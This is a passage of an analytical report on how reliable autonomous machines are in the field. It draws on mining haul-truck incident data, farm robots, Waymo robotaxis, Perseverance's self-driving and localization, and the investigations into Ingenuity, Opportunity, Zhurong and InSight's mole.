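The large improvements were mostly in areas that the mine had reorganised. Drivers had been hurting their backs, shoulders and necks when excavators dropped heavy loads into their trucks or when they drove over rough ground, and driverless trucks have no one in the cab to be hurt. Failures to give way disappeared because the control system does not let two driverless trucks use the same stretch of road. Driverless trucks were much worse at keeping to their path. Excluding injuries, they had more incidents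 per hour than manned trucks, at about 860 compared with 735.

Wet roads account for much of this. Haight and Burgess-Limerick attribute 27 percent of the driverless incidents to them, or about 234 per million hours. For manned trucks, rough, wet and slippery roads together led to about 55 incidents per million hours. Some of this fourfold difference probably comes from how incidents are recorded. A driverless truck has an exact lane, so the control system can register every departure from it, whereas a driver who skids briefly may not report it. The early software also made the problem worse by cutting a truck's speed abruptly from 60 km/h when it entered a 20 km/h zone.

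The same study's more favorable figure, a 91 percent fall in the mine's overall incident rate, needs caution. The rate fell from 589 per million hours in the first year to 51 in the last, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick repeat this as evidence of improvement. But the yearly rates never exceed 858, while the average for the whole period is 921. An average cannot be higher than every value that goes into it, so the two must rest on different counts or hours. The comparison between manned and driverless trucks is safer to use because it is consistent with the overall average.

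Mining companies report larger benefits. BHP reports 75 percent fewer collision incidents with driverless trucks at Jimblebar than at its mines without them. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at sites with driverless trucks and 2.76 at sites with manned ones. Most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, so other differences between its mines may contribute to the gap. Still, the improvement in collisions is probably real, since contact with other machines also fell by about 72 percent within Jimblebar.

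The incidents suggest that much of this reliability comes from restricting the trucks' surroundings, because the trucks tend to fail when the mine's controls lapse. They slide when nobody has set a speed limit for a wet road, hit banks that nobody has surveyed, and meet vehicles whose drivers misread the screen. Their sensors often cannot compensate for these lapses. Pascoe and colleagues found that the trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider, and mining staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that object detection worked poorly in reverse.

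In May 2019, a semi-automatic bulldozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was pushing earth back and forth along a fixed strip when an excavator strayed into its path. The only protection was a rule that barred manned machines from active strips, as no collision-avoidance system was running. The bulldozer reversed into the excavator and kept hitting it as it continued toward its programmed position. After about 14 seconds, its tracks lost traction and its control system shut it down. The trainee supervising it from a remote station was busy finding a fault in another bulldozer. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

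Stricter separation seems to prevent such accidents. More than 50 underground mines have installed semi-automatic loaders since 2006, usually in zones closed to all other vehicles and to people on foot. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these machines, which they attribute partly to this separation. But a mine cannot always change its layout to suit a robot. One mine they visited gave up on automatic loaders because its ramps branched off a tight spiral. Human drivers had forced their loaders round the turns, sometimes scraping the walls, but the automatic loaders stopped whenever they came too close to the walls.

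Automation is also part of the explanation, because it allows roads to be reserved so precisely and removes driver fatigue and distraction. No mine in these records ran the trucks without the restrictions, so the effects of automation and restriction cannot be separated properly. Some newer sites let manned and driverless haul trucks share roads, but at one of them the control system treats manned trucks as if they were driverless, so their drivers are still subject to the same traffic control.

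### What the counts leave out

The number of incidents depends heavily on which records are used. Jimblebar's own records contain 432 driverless truck incidents from five financial years, about eight times as many as the public database lists for all of Western Australia over more than eleven years. Mines only have to report certain kinds of incident to the regulator. Pascoe and colleagues first searched Jimblebar's records for incidents filed under health and safety, then found that staff had filed a significant share of the driverless truck incidents under financial impact. Searching only the safety category would have made the trucks look safer than they were.

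Definitions of a near miss vary even more. Rio Tinto's figure of 0.27 near-collisions per million hours is a thousandth of Jimblebar's rate of possible collisions with driverless trucks. The real danger is unlikely to differ by that much. Jimblebar counted cases in which a truck detected a machine that might cross its path. In many of them the truck may simply have slowed down as intended, and a company that counts only the closest calls would leave those out and get a far lower number.

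Injury claims have a similar weakness. Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* (2024) states that the company's system had moved more than 8.6 billion tonnes with no reported injuries. The injury to the water cart driver shows that driverless haulage in general has not been free of injuries, although the regulator's report does not name the truck's maker. Pascoe and colleagues also list three injuries to people working on driverless trucks at Jimblebar. One person hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was hurt when a braking device engaged suddenly during a test, and a third touched a spinning lidar that appeared to be still. Whether these count as injuries from automation is a matter of judgement.

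Public incident summaries also omit how much the machines were used. The Western Australian database does not give the hours that trucks drove, so a rise in slides could mean worse roads or simply more trucks. Judging how well trucks cope with rain would require their hours and speeds on wet roads, not just their total hours, because a mine that slows or parks its trucks in every storm will have few slides. Tonnage is an even rougher measure because it leaves out the work that a mine postponed.

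A mine's production figures also don't show how much people help the trucks. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023) reports interviews with 25 workers at a Western Australian mine about their jobs after the trucks became driverless. Their remaining tasks included building the virtual mine, clearing objects that the trucks had detected and calling trucks into the loading area. Others had to drive stranded trucks by hand or tip a load remotely when a truck failed to finish the job. Many of these actions would count as interventions in a research trial.

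Sometimes workers solve a robot's problem before its designers do. At the NorthParkes mine in Australia, dust settled on the cameras and laser scanners of underground loaders and stopped the automation. While the designers were considering how to build a cleaning mechanism into the machines, the crews found a way to dump water on the sensors. NorthParkes needed three attempts to introduce these loaders successfully. Some other mines have abandoned theirs, so totals from working fleets include only the sites where automation lasted.

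Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injuries and near misses that US mines reported between 2010 and 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment. The US had far fewer of these machines than Australia, so the absence of incidents is only weak evidence that the machines were safe.

### Farms and public roads

A company that sells farm robots has less control over where they work than a mining company, which owns its roads and employs the people who use them. Customers' fields differ, and the same field changes as the crop grows. Burro, a maker of autonomous robots, has collected eight years of data from machines in use. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026), the company's own account, describes conditions that simulation had not predicted, including sensor interference and changes inside greenhouses. Reflected satellite signals are another difficulty. If a signal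 bounces off a metal frame and travels ten metres further than the direct route, the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite by ten metres.

A manufacturer's account like this is useful for learning what goes wrong, but independent trials would be better evidence of how often. Burro's eight years refer to the company's experience, and running many machines for one season is a different test from running one machine for eight. The research trials in corn and sugar beet reported how far a robot drove between collisions or rescues. For a commercial weeding or spraying machine, a grower would also need to know the area it covered each season, how many plants it damaged or missed, and how many days it stayed in the shed because the ground was too wet or the crop too tall. Keeping a farm robot out of those conditions can make it reliable, much as speed zones do for a haul truck,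 but the grower loses out if the weeds keep growing while it is idle.

Waymo's driverless taxis also have to work on roads that their operator cannot close or resurface. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Unlike the Western Australian database, this record includes the distance driven and a comparison with human drivers. But on 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says these events involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not affect its injury-crash rate. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide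 for the second time that year, while its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

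## The driving records of Mars rovers

NASA drives its Mars rovers cautiously because it cannot control the conditions they drive in, as a mine can for its haul trucks by flattening the ground and keeping them off wet ramps. A team on Earth studies the logs and changes the settings when the terrain differs from what it expected. Nobody can free a stuck rover by hand, so the engineers investigate even small faults, and they publish many of their findings.

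NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built and operates Perseverance, a six-wheeled rover that landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues) reports that by 11 December 2025, its operators had commanded more than 42.3 km of driving, over 90 percent of it autonomous. NASA (2026) reports that on 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke the distance record for any vehicle on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives its total as 45.22 km, just beyond the 45.16 km the earlier rover Opportunity drove in almost 15 years. The autonomous share was still above 90 percent.

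The 42.3 km total measures commanded distance, so it can't be compared directly with the 45.22 km that Perseverance had driven by the later date. For the day of the first total, in December 2025, IFLScience gives 39.96 km driven, about 2.3 km less than the commanded distance. Wheel slip probably explains part of the gap. Perseverance therefore drove about 5.3 km between the two dates, not the 2.9 km found by subtracting one total from the other.

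### How Perseverance drives

A radio signal takes about 12 minutes to reach Mars at its average distance, so nobody can steer a rover in real time. Planners usually send instructions once per sol, a Martian day of 24 hours and 40 minutes. They mark waypoints and draw "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones on images taken from orbit, and the rover finds its own way between the waypoints. Humans normally choose the waypoints, but generative AI chose them for two demonstration drives in December 2025, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

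The self-driving software, AutoNav, detects large rocks and steep slopes from their shape. It does not detect sand, so planners mark sandy areas as keep-out zones, according to a NASA mission update.

*Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the rover drives. It moves in steps of about one metre and takes a pair of stereo images at the start of each. A dedicated image-processing computer calculates the depth of the scene and how far the rover has moved since the last pair. The main computer adds the depths to a map of the terrain and chooses the next step. The computers do this while the rover is moving, so the newest images in the map date from two steps before the one being planned. Because the rover may slip in the meantime, the software checks the chosen step again just before the rover takes it.

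Perseverance's predecessor Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has to stop for these calculations. It can drive at about 103 metres per hour when it tracks its motion using only its wheels and inertial unit, but at 11 metres per hour with both visual odometry and hazard avoidance, so its operators have a reason to leave the checks off. Perseverance averages 93 metres per hour when it drives itself, slightly faster than when it follows a path planned on Earth.

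AutoNav can also drive through more densely packed rocks. Curiosity's older software models the rover as a disc wide enough to cover it at any angle, which rules out many gaps that the rover could fit through. AutoNav checks the ground under each wheel separately. In summer 2023, it took Perseverance across a boulder field 520 metres wide. The rover drove 759 metres, and much of the extra distance came from going around rocks that the orbital images had not shown. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) reports that the crossing took six sols of autonomous driving, and quotes a planner's estimate that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more.

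The 90 percent figure includes driving in which the rover did not choose its own path. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) gives a full breakdown of the distance driven up to September 2024. AutoNav steered around hazards for about 75 percent of the distance. For another 15 percent, the rover mapped the terrain but followed a path from Earth regardless of the map. The paper counts both as autonomous, along with a small share in which the rover would have stopped at a hazard instead of avoiding it.

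Between drives, people also look at the images, correct the rover's position and plan the next route. The farthest Perseverance has driven without such a review is 699.9 metres, over three sols.

### Visual odometry on bland ground

Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, were the first rovers to use visual odometry on another planet. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies explain in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that it let the rovers detect and correct for unexpected slip. Slip is the share of the commanded movement that the rover fails to make. At 80 percent slip, the wheels turn far enough to cover five metres for every metre the rover advances. Without visual odometry, a rover could dig itself into sand while its wheel measurements showed normal progress.

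Perseverance has used visual odometry on over 99 percent of its driving, with a success rate of 99.83 percent. But in late November and early December 2024, near the top of the crater rim, the rover crossed about 75 metres of ground so bland that the software often could not find and track enough features. Maimone and colleagues counted 34 failures there, 42 percent of the mission's total up to 11 December 2025.

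These figures allow rough estimates of two failure rates. If 34 failures are 42 percent of the total, there were about 81 failures. If those are 0.17 percent of all attempts, the rover made about 48,000 attempts. This is consistent with the distance driven, since one attempt per metre over 42.3 km would give about 42,000, and turns on the spot would add more. At the same spacing, the bland stretch accounts for about 75 attempts. Shorter steps would mean more attempts and a somewhat lower failure rate.

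| Ground | Distance | Failures | Attempts (estimate) | Failure rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland stretch | 75 m | 34 | 75–85 | 40–45% |
| Everywhere else | 42.2 km | about 47 | about 48,000 | 0.1% |
| Whole mission | 42.3 km | about 81 | about 48,000 | 0.17% |

On the worst single drive, visual odometry failed 21 times over 50 metres, which supports the higher rate. It was about 400 times as likely to fail on the bland stretch as elsewhere, so the mission-wide average is a poor estimate of the failure rate on either kind of ground.

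A success here means that the software reached an estimate, accurate or not. The 99.83 percent also comes from lighting that people had partly selected, because the planners keep the cameras out of some difficult conditions. Maimone told collectSPACE that, because of glare, the team parks the rover by mid-afternoon if it is driving towards the sun. On the longest one-day drive, 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, the team took the slope of the ground into account so that the rover could drive as late as possible before the sun entered the cameras' view.

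On the first two of the three drives across the bland stretch, the rover's fault protection stopped it after visual odometry failed repeatedly. For the third, on 3 December 2024, the planners switched this protection off and required only one successful estimate every 20 metres. They thought this was safe because the previous drives had shown that the ground was firm, and because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, then worked normally again once the rover reached ground with more texture.

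This change did not make the software better at handling bland ground. The team had decided that the rover could cross it with fewer measurements, and on soft sand the same decision might have buried the wheels. The team was able to make this decision because the software reported its own failures. On smooth snow in Quebec, by contrast, DROID-SLAM kept producing estimates even when their errors exceeded 40 percent.

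### Complex terrain and loose slopes

The bland stretch came at the end of a difficult year. For three years, AutoNav had handled nearly all the driving on the crater floor with cautious settings. It would not plan a path over ground tilted more than 16 degrees, a limit engineers had based on a Curiosity test rover's worst results in pure sand dunes. On 20 March 2024, sol 1096, Perseverance entered an area of rocks and slopes where these settings often left no permissible path, and several drives ended early.

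For the next two months, planners drove the rover manually, and only over ground they could judge safe from its latest images. It averaged 43 metres per driving sol, compared with 130 metres on AutoNav drives. The cautious limits had protected the rover but reduced its daily distance by two-thirds.

JPL set up a group of planners, fault analysts and AutoNav's original developers to find out which limits it could safely relax. The group reviewed past faults and restored a simulation program that generates many random terrains. It raised the permitted tilt to 20 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly from 25 to 20 cm after confirming that the rover did not need the extra margin. These changes alone did not end the manual driving. The team raised the tilt limit on 18 April, but the rover returned to regular autonomous driving only after 24 May, when it took an earlier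 turn-off than planned and reached a flat river valley.

In August, the rover began to climb towards the crater rim, and its first two uphill drives stopped because the slope exceeded 20 degrees. The team raised the planning limit to 24 degrees after thousands of simulated drives showed that the new limit was safe. They kept a separate safeguard that stops the rover if its measured tilt exceeds 25 degrees. AutoNav could then find paths again, but excessive slip cut short four of the next five drives, between sols 1251 and 1264, because the slopes were more slippery than the team expected.

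The most surprising slope was Summerland Trail, which the rover started to climb on 28 September 2024. (Maimone and colleagues give the year as 2025, but Verma and colleagues date sol 1281 to 26 September 2024, and the climb began on sol 1283.) Route planners had expected an easy drive because the slope was a moderate 15 to 20 degrees and looked like ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. But the soil was much looser, and many drives stopped because of slip. As with the April snow in Quebec, the ground looked familiar in images but behaved differently under the wheels.

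The planners noticed rocks showing through the soil on the north side of the hill and guessed that the ground there would be less slippery. Over about three weeks, they tried driving across the slope, backwards, and both at once until the rover reached the rocks and could climb to the top.

At Summerland, the team also began using local slip tables. A slip table lists the expected slip at each angle of tilt. AutoNav uses it to calculate where each wheel might end up after the next metre, and rejects the step if any of those places looks unsafe. Before Summerland, the rover used one table everywhere, based on data from Curiosity and a test rover. Now people compare recent slip measurements with several stored tables and choose the best match for the area. With a suitable table, they can let the rover continue at up to 80 percent slip instead of stopping it at 60 percent. Local tables improve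 AutoNav's predictions, but only after the rover has driven on the new ground and people have studied the results.

The adjustments did not work everywhere. At a site called Midtoya, the rover slipped by more than 94 percent on slopes of about 20 degrees, so its wheels turned roughly 17 metres for each metre of progress. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock there.

### Steering motors, brakes and wheels

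In the second half of 2023, Perseverance's steering motors began to stall when the wheels pushed against rocks, some of which were mostly buried and fixed in place. The stalls exposed a fault in the brakes, which sometimes closed while a motor was still turning too fast. JPL allows each motor only five of these "hard brakes" in its lifetime because they can damage it. By sol 1052, one steering motor had undergone three in 156 sols, and the team stopped driving for two weeks.

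Engineers traced the problem to Perseverance's brakes. Unlike Curiosity's, they were paired to save electronics, and the two brakes in a pair could only open or close together. When one motor stalled, its brake could not close until the other motor had stopped. Meanwhile, the stalled motor sprang back, and it was turning too fast when the brake closed. The team changed nine settings so that the software would detect a rising current before a full stall and slow both motors under control. Later logs contained several events that would probably have caused hard brakes under the old settings.

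This fix worked against stalls, but it had a side effect that became clear only months later on Mars. After Summerland Trail, the steering motors repeatedly drew too much current on easy ground, where no rock was resisting the wheels. Maimone and colleagues explain that, with the new settings, the software stopped tracking the motors' rotation once it had released them, so it timed the electric current badly when it started them again. The team solved the problem by extending the tracking to 120 seconds.

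Rocky ground had earlier damaged Curiosity's wheels in ways that tests before launch had not predicted. The team later added traction-control software, which adjusts each wheel's speed as it climbs over a rock, so that the other wheels push it against the rock with less force. The software can slow further damage. Perseverance has an improved wheel design, according to McHenry and colleagues.

The original tests of Perseverance's motors had also assumed a much shorter mission. JPL designed the rover to drive 20 km and tested the motors to the equivalent of 40 km. Because NASA now wants the rover to keep working for many more years, engineers have tested the motors to 150 km to support a planned total of 100 km. They also found that the rover used its brakes much more often than their model had predicted, so they changed how the brakes release at the start of a drive. They tried the new procedure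 on Mars on 4 September 2025. When JPL published *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), the motors had passed but brake tests were still under way.

These durability tests delayed other improvements. JPL had no spare motors, so it took some from the full-size test rover on which engineers try out new software. That rover could not drive for months, and then could drive only with its two middle wheels rolling freely. When Perseverance received a major software update in August 2025, the team kept some new driving features switched off because it had not finished testing them. The robotics operations team also lost 25 members, more than half of its staff, between September 2024 and December 2025, and budget cuts meant that JPL replaced only 40 percent of them. Perseverance's ability to cope with new terrain depends partly on this team, so losing engineers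 could make the rover less robust even if none of its parts wore out.

### Global localization and failing memory

Visual odometry accumulates error even when it works, and on a long drive the rover's estimated position can be wrong by up to 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). As the uncertainty grows, AutoNav enlarges the keep-out zones, and it may eventually find no permissible path and end the drive. For most of the mission, specialists on Earth then had to match a panorama from the rover with images from orbit and send back the correct position, which could take a day or more.

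Global localization lets the rover find its own position. The rover takes five overlapping pairs of stereo images, converts them into an overhead view and slides this view across a stored orbital map to find the best match. In tests on 264 panoramas from earlier stops, the average error was 0.36 metres, and 99 percent of the results were within 0.93 metres of the position found by human experts. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team then got it to work on Mars.

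The calculations run on a commercial phone processor that originally relayed data to the Ingenuity helicopter, which last flew in January 2024. This processor is much faster than the rover's main computers but has little protection against radiation, so the team had the software compute each position twice and accept it only if the results were identical. In the first trials, the rover did not use the new positions for driving.

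In January 2025, two runs on the same images gave results that differed by one millimetre. The error itself was harmless, but it showed that something had changed the data. The team wrote a program that fills a large block of memory with known patterns, waits up to 30 seconds and reads them back. It found memory cells that sometimes changed from 1 to 0. Ageing or radiation could have weakened them. JPL mentions about 25 damaged bits, while Maimone and colleagues report at least 46. The number rose from one test to the next, so both figures may be right for different dates.

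The team then wrote software that reserves the damaged parts of the memory so that no other program can use them. But new weak cells kept appearing, so requiring identical results was too strict. The team now accepts two results if their positions and uncertainties agree to within 10 cm. One of the radiation-resistant main computers compares the results, and if a run fails, the processor tries again.

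Repeating a calculation catches memory errors, but both runs can make the same mistake if the software matches the images to the wrong place. So the main computer also rejects a position if the match is too uncertain or the correction is too large.

On 2 February 2026, after a drive of 159 metres, the first run failed because an image file was corrupted. The next two runs gave identical results, and the rover corrected its estimated position by 1.27 metres and reduced its uncertainty from 8.4 to 1.5 metres. The second use, two weeks later, needed no retry and corrected the position by 35 cm. Two successes are little evidence of reliability over years, especially with memory that is still deteriorating. But the first came on fairly featureless ground, and the system recovered from a real fault without help. By October 2026, Maimone was describing software that lets the rover check its position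 against orbital maps during a drive.

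## Investigations of machines lost on Mars

When visual odometry failed on ground with few visible features, the Perseverance rover could stop and wait for instructions. Ingenuity, the 1.8 kg helicopter it carried to Mars, had to land within seconds. On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity could not track its motion over smooth sand, landed hard and broke its rotor blades.

JPL built Ingenuity to find out whether a helicopter could fly in the thin Martian air, and planned up to five flights in 30 days. Ingenuity made 72 flights in almost three years and covered about 17 km. Engineers from JPL and the drone maker AeroVironment investigated its loss, and JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) summarises their conclusions ahead of a full technical report.

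### How Ingenuity measured its speed

Ingenuity carried an inertial unit, a laser rangefinder that measured its height, and a downward-facing black-and-white camera. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025) describes how the software combined their measurements in a Kalman filter, which weights each measurement by its expected accuracy. Visual odometry corrected the drift in the inertial estimate.

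A single camera measures angles but not distances, which is why the height mattered. Once the software has subtracted the helicopter's own rotation, its sideways speed is

*v* = *hω*

where *h* is the height and *ω* is the rate, in radians per second, at which a stone directly below moves across the view. At a height of 12 metres, a stone that moves by five degrees per second means a speed of about 1 m/s.

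Without stones to track, the software has to rely on the inertial unit. In Mars's gravity, a tilt error of one degree throws the speed estimate off by about 0.8 m/s after 12 seconds. JPL had designed Ingenuity to touch down at no more than about 0.5 m/s sideways, so a one-degree error could make landing dangerous.

The designers had planned for an easier task. According to *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021), they designed the visual odometry for a limited computer and flights of about 90 seconds over flat terrain. The test site was also pebbly, so the camera had plenty of visual features to track.

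Roboticists already knew that regions without visual texture were prevalent on Mars. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes these regions and explains that rover operators manually pointed the cameras towards more textured ground. Ingenuity's camera was fixed in place, which was a reasonable simplification for five flights over a carefully chosen site.

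### The changes that kept it flying

After the test flights, Ingenuity became a scout for Perseverance and had to fly over the terrain ahead of the rover. Its software assumed that every feature it tracked was on flat ground. In NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors*, chief pilot Håvard Grip explains that this caused trouble over hills because higher ground is closer to the camera, so features on it move across the image faster. The software treated the difference as movement by the helicopter, which gave the helicopter a wrong heading and sent it off course.

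Ingenuity's navigation software assumed that the ground was flat. The team couldn't remove this assumption before Flight 9, in July 2021, which crossed an eroded crater and uneven ground. Instead, they simulated the flight, adjusted the navigation settings and slowed the helicopter where it dipped into the crater. They also gave it a landing area with a radius of 50 metres, much larger than before. It landed about 47 metres from the centre.

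A software update in November 2022 corrected the flat-ground error more directly. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) reports that Ingenuity could now use elevation maps to tell changes in the terrain from its own movement. It could also pick the safest visible landing site during a flight. However, Ingenuity still needed visible texture on the ground to navigate, and smooth sand has little.

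Other changes adapted Ingenuity to the seasons. JPL had designed it for the Martian spring, and in winter its batteries could no longer run the heaters all night. The team let the helicopter shut down each night and cool to about −80 °C, although many of its electronic parts were not made for such cold. In summer the air was thinner, so the rotors had to spin faster. A dust storm delayed Flight 19 by a month and left dust on the camera window, so the team had the software ignore the affected parts of the image.

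In 2022, the inclinometer on the Ingenuity helicopter failed. This sensor measured the direction of gravity before take-off so that the software could calculate the helicopter's tilt. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* explains that the accelerometers in the inertial unit could do the same job slightly less accurately. Before Ingenuity reached Mars, the team had written a patch that replaced the inclinometer's output with data from the inertial unit, and the rest of the software ran as before. The helicopter flew again that June.

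### Earlier trouble over sand

The first clear warning about featureless ground came more than two years before the crash. Cacan, one of Ingenuity's pilots, explains in *Flight 19* that the team chose the landing site for Flight 18, in December 2021, because it had no rocks that could damage the helicopter. The site had so few rocks that the software reported too little to track during the landing. Because the helicopter navigated by tracking landmarks such as rocks with its camera, the sites that looked safest for landing could be the worst for navigation.

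Taking off again was also risky, because the fault protection might respond to the lack of features by landing the helicopter mid-climb. The team changed the settings to make this less likely, and the helicopter left the site safely on Flight 19 in February 2022. As with Perseverance's later crossing of bland ground, the change let the vehicle continue despite poor measurements, without improving them.

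On Flight 70, in December 2023, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had yet encountered, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Chief engineer Travis Brown said at a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" there, though no more than on some past flights.

On 6 January 2024, the same problem triggered an emergency landing on Flight 71. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed it was designed for, then bounced and ploughed through the sand. It appeared undamaged.

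### Flight 72

Twelve days later, the team sent Ingenuity straight up to check its systems and find out exactly where it was. The following sequence comes from JPL's accounts from January and December 2024, though the time when contact was lost is estimated from the height and rate of descent.

| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–14 s | The helicopter climbs to 12 metres |
| 14–19 s | It hovers for 4.5 seconds and takes pictures |
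| 19 s | It starts to descend at about 1 m/s |
| about 20 s | The software can no longer find enough features to track |
| about 30 s | Contact is lost about a metre above the ground, according to the January account |
| by 32 s | The helicopter is on the ground and silent |

The software therefore lacked reliable visual information for almost the whole descent. In the most likely scenario, the helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving quickly sideways, and the impact made it pitch and roll. The stiff rotor had to tilt with the body, and this put more load on the spinning blades than they could bear. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the motors drew so much power that the radio link failed.

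JPL has not given a touchdown speed for Flight 72, but the landing position allows a rough estimate. Ingenuity ended up about 10 metres from its take-off point, whereas on five earlier vertical hops it had landed within about 1.2 metres. If it drifted the whole way during the last 12 seconds and its sideways speed grew steadily, it reached about 1.7 m/s, more than three times the design limit. The true speed could be lower, because the helicopter may have bounced or slid part of the way.

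### How certain the explanation is

The investigators are more certain about some parts of this account than others. The loss of features appears in the data sent during the flight. They inferred the high sideways speed, partly from marks in the sand like those left by Flight 71. Structural analysis and the similar damage to all four blades support the idea that bending broke them.

The explanation for the broken blades changed during the investigation. *It's sort of been invincible until this moment* (Wall, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the team thought the helicopter had come down at an angle and struck the ground with its rotor. By December, Grip was telling CBS News that none of the blades had touched the surface (*Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs for follow-on*). The team had suspected the featureless sand from the start.

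The order of events just before touchdown is still unclear. If the blades broke on impact and this cut off the radio, contact should have lasted until touchdown, but it ended a metre above the ground. The height measurement may have been slightly wrong, or the last second of data may not have reached the rover. Grip also told the briefing that wear similar to metal fatigue, or unseen damage from Flight 71, could have made the blades break just before landing.

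The lack of texture probably did not destroy the helicopter by itself, because Flight 71 had survived a fast landing after similar navigation trouble. Grip thinks Flight 72 came down on a steeper slope than any other flight. The investigators name the bland terrain as the root cause, "possibly in combination with high local slopes", and describe the sequence as the most likely of several. They recommend navigation that works with fewer features and better handling of flight data when something goes wrong.

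### Opportunity, Zhurong and InSight's digging probe

The solar-powered rover Opportunity landed in 2004 for a mission of 90 sols and was still working in 2018, when a dust storm spread around the planet. When the sun is overhead, dust with an optical depth of *τ* lets through a fraction e^−*τ* of direct sunlight. The last estimate of *τ* from Opportunity was 10.8, which means about one part in 49,000 got through. Scattered light still reached the panels, but they produced only 22 watt-hours on 10 June, the day of the rover's last message.

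NASA sent more than a thousand commands over the following months, partly in the hope that seasonal winds would clean the panels. It ended the mission in February 2019. Its engineers thought that the rover had run out of power and that its clock might also have been wrong, which would have kept it from listening for commands at the scheduled times. Without data from the rover, they could not determine which fault had prevented its recovery.

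China's Zhurong rover landed in May 2021 with a planned life of about three months. It drove 1,921 metres in a year, then went into hibernation in May 2022 to get through the winter and its dust. It was supposed to wake by itself in December, once its parts were warmer than −15 °C and its panels could supply more than 140 watts, but it never did. In April 2023 Zhang Rongqiao, the chief designer of China's Mars programme, said the most likely reason was that more dust than expected had settled on the panels.

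The stationary InSight lander carried a "mole", a spike about 40 cm long with a hammer inside, built by the German Aerospace Center to dig as deep as five metres and measure the heat coming from the planet's interior. Each hammer blow also pushed the mole backwards, so it needed loose soil to close around it and hold it by friction. The soil at the landing site clumped together instead and left a gap, so the mole bounced in place.

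The team tried for almost two years to help the mole by pressing on its side and then its top with the scoop on the lander's arm. They gave up in January 2021, when the top of the mole was only two or three centimetres below the surface.

| Machine | Design assumption | Condition it met | Warning | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity | Flat, pebbly ground | Steep, smooth sand ripples | Two years from Flight 18, 12 days from Flight 71, 12 seconds in the air | Routes around sand, or navigation that needs fewer features |
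| Opportunity | 90 sols of usable sunlight | A storm that blocked nearly all direct sunlight | About ten days | A power source other than sunlight |
| Zhurong | Enough power to wake after winter | Probably more dust on the panels than expected | Falling power before hibernation | A way to clean the panels |
| InSight's mole | Loose soil that grips the probe | Soil that clumped and left a gap | None before digging began | A way to hold the probe down until the soil grips it |

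More warning did not always give the team more options. Opportunity's operators knew about the storm for days, but the rover could not store enough energy to wait it out. After Flight 71, Ingenuity's team could have tried to avoid more sand, but the helicopter was already in it and had to take off from there.

### Failure outside and inside the specification

Ingenuity had flown 67 more flights than planned when it crashed, over terrain that JPL had not designed it for. Opportunity was also long past its planned life when the storm hit. Both losses are therefore consistent with what the engineers originally promised.

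The mole failed in its first weeks, at the chosen landing site. It had been built to deal with the soil, and the soil differed from what its designers had assumed. Of the four failures, this one reflects most seriously on design, because the specification itself was wrong. Zhurong is harder to classify. It had outlived its planned three months, but the automatic sleep and wake function its designers had given it did not bring it back after the winter.

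Judged as missions, Opportunity and Ingenuity were successes, and it would be unfair to treat their eventual loss as a lack of robustness. Opportunity worked for more than 50 times its planned life. Ingenuity had done its job after five flights, and NASA gained far more by risking it over difficult ground than it would have by parking it.

A planned life is a minimum that engineers want to be very confident of reaching, so a well-built machine should usually exceed it. Long survival is also evidence only about the conditions the machine experienced. Ingenuity's phone processor, battery and sensors still worked after the crash, despite almost three years of cold and radiation, but its dozens of flights over rocky ground are little evidence of how well its navigation would work over sand. Its long life also depended on engineers who rewrote its software, changed its routes and decided when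 it should fly, so its record is stronger evidence about the helicopter and its team together than about the helicopter alone.

### Causes without failure rates

An investigation like JPL's can trace a failure from one event to the next and rule out some explanations. For example, the matching damage to Ingenuity's four blades helped rule out a rotor strike. The findings are useful to designers even if the accident happened only once, because any helicopter that measures its speed with a downward camera could fail in the same way.

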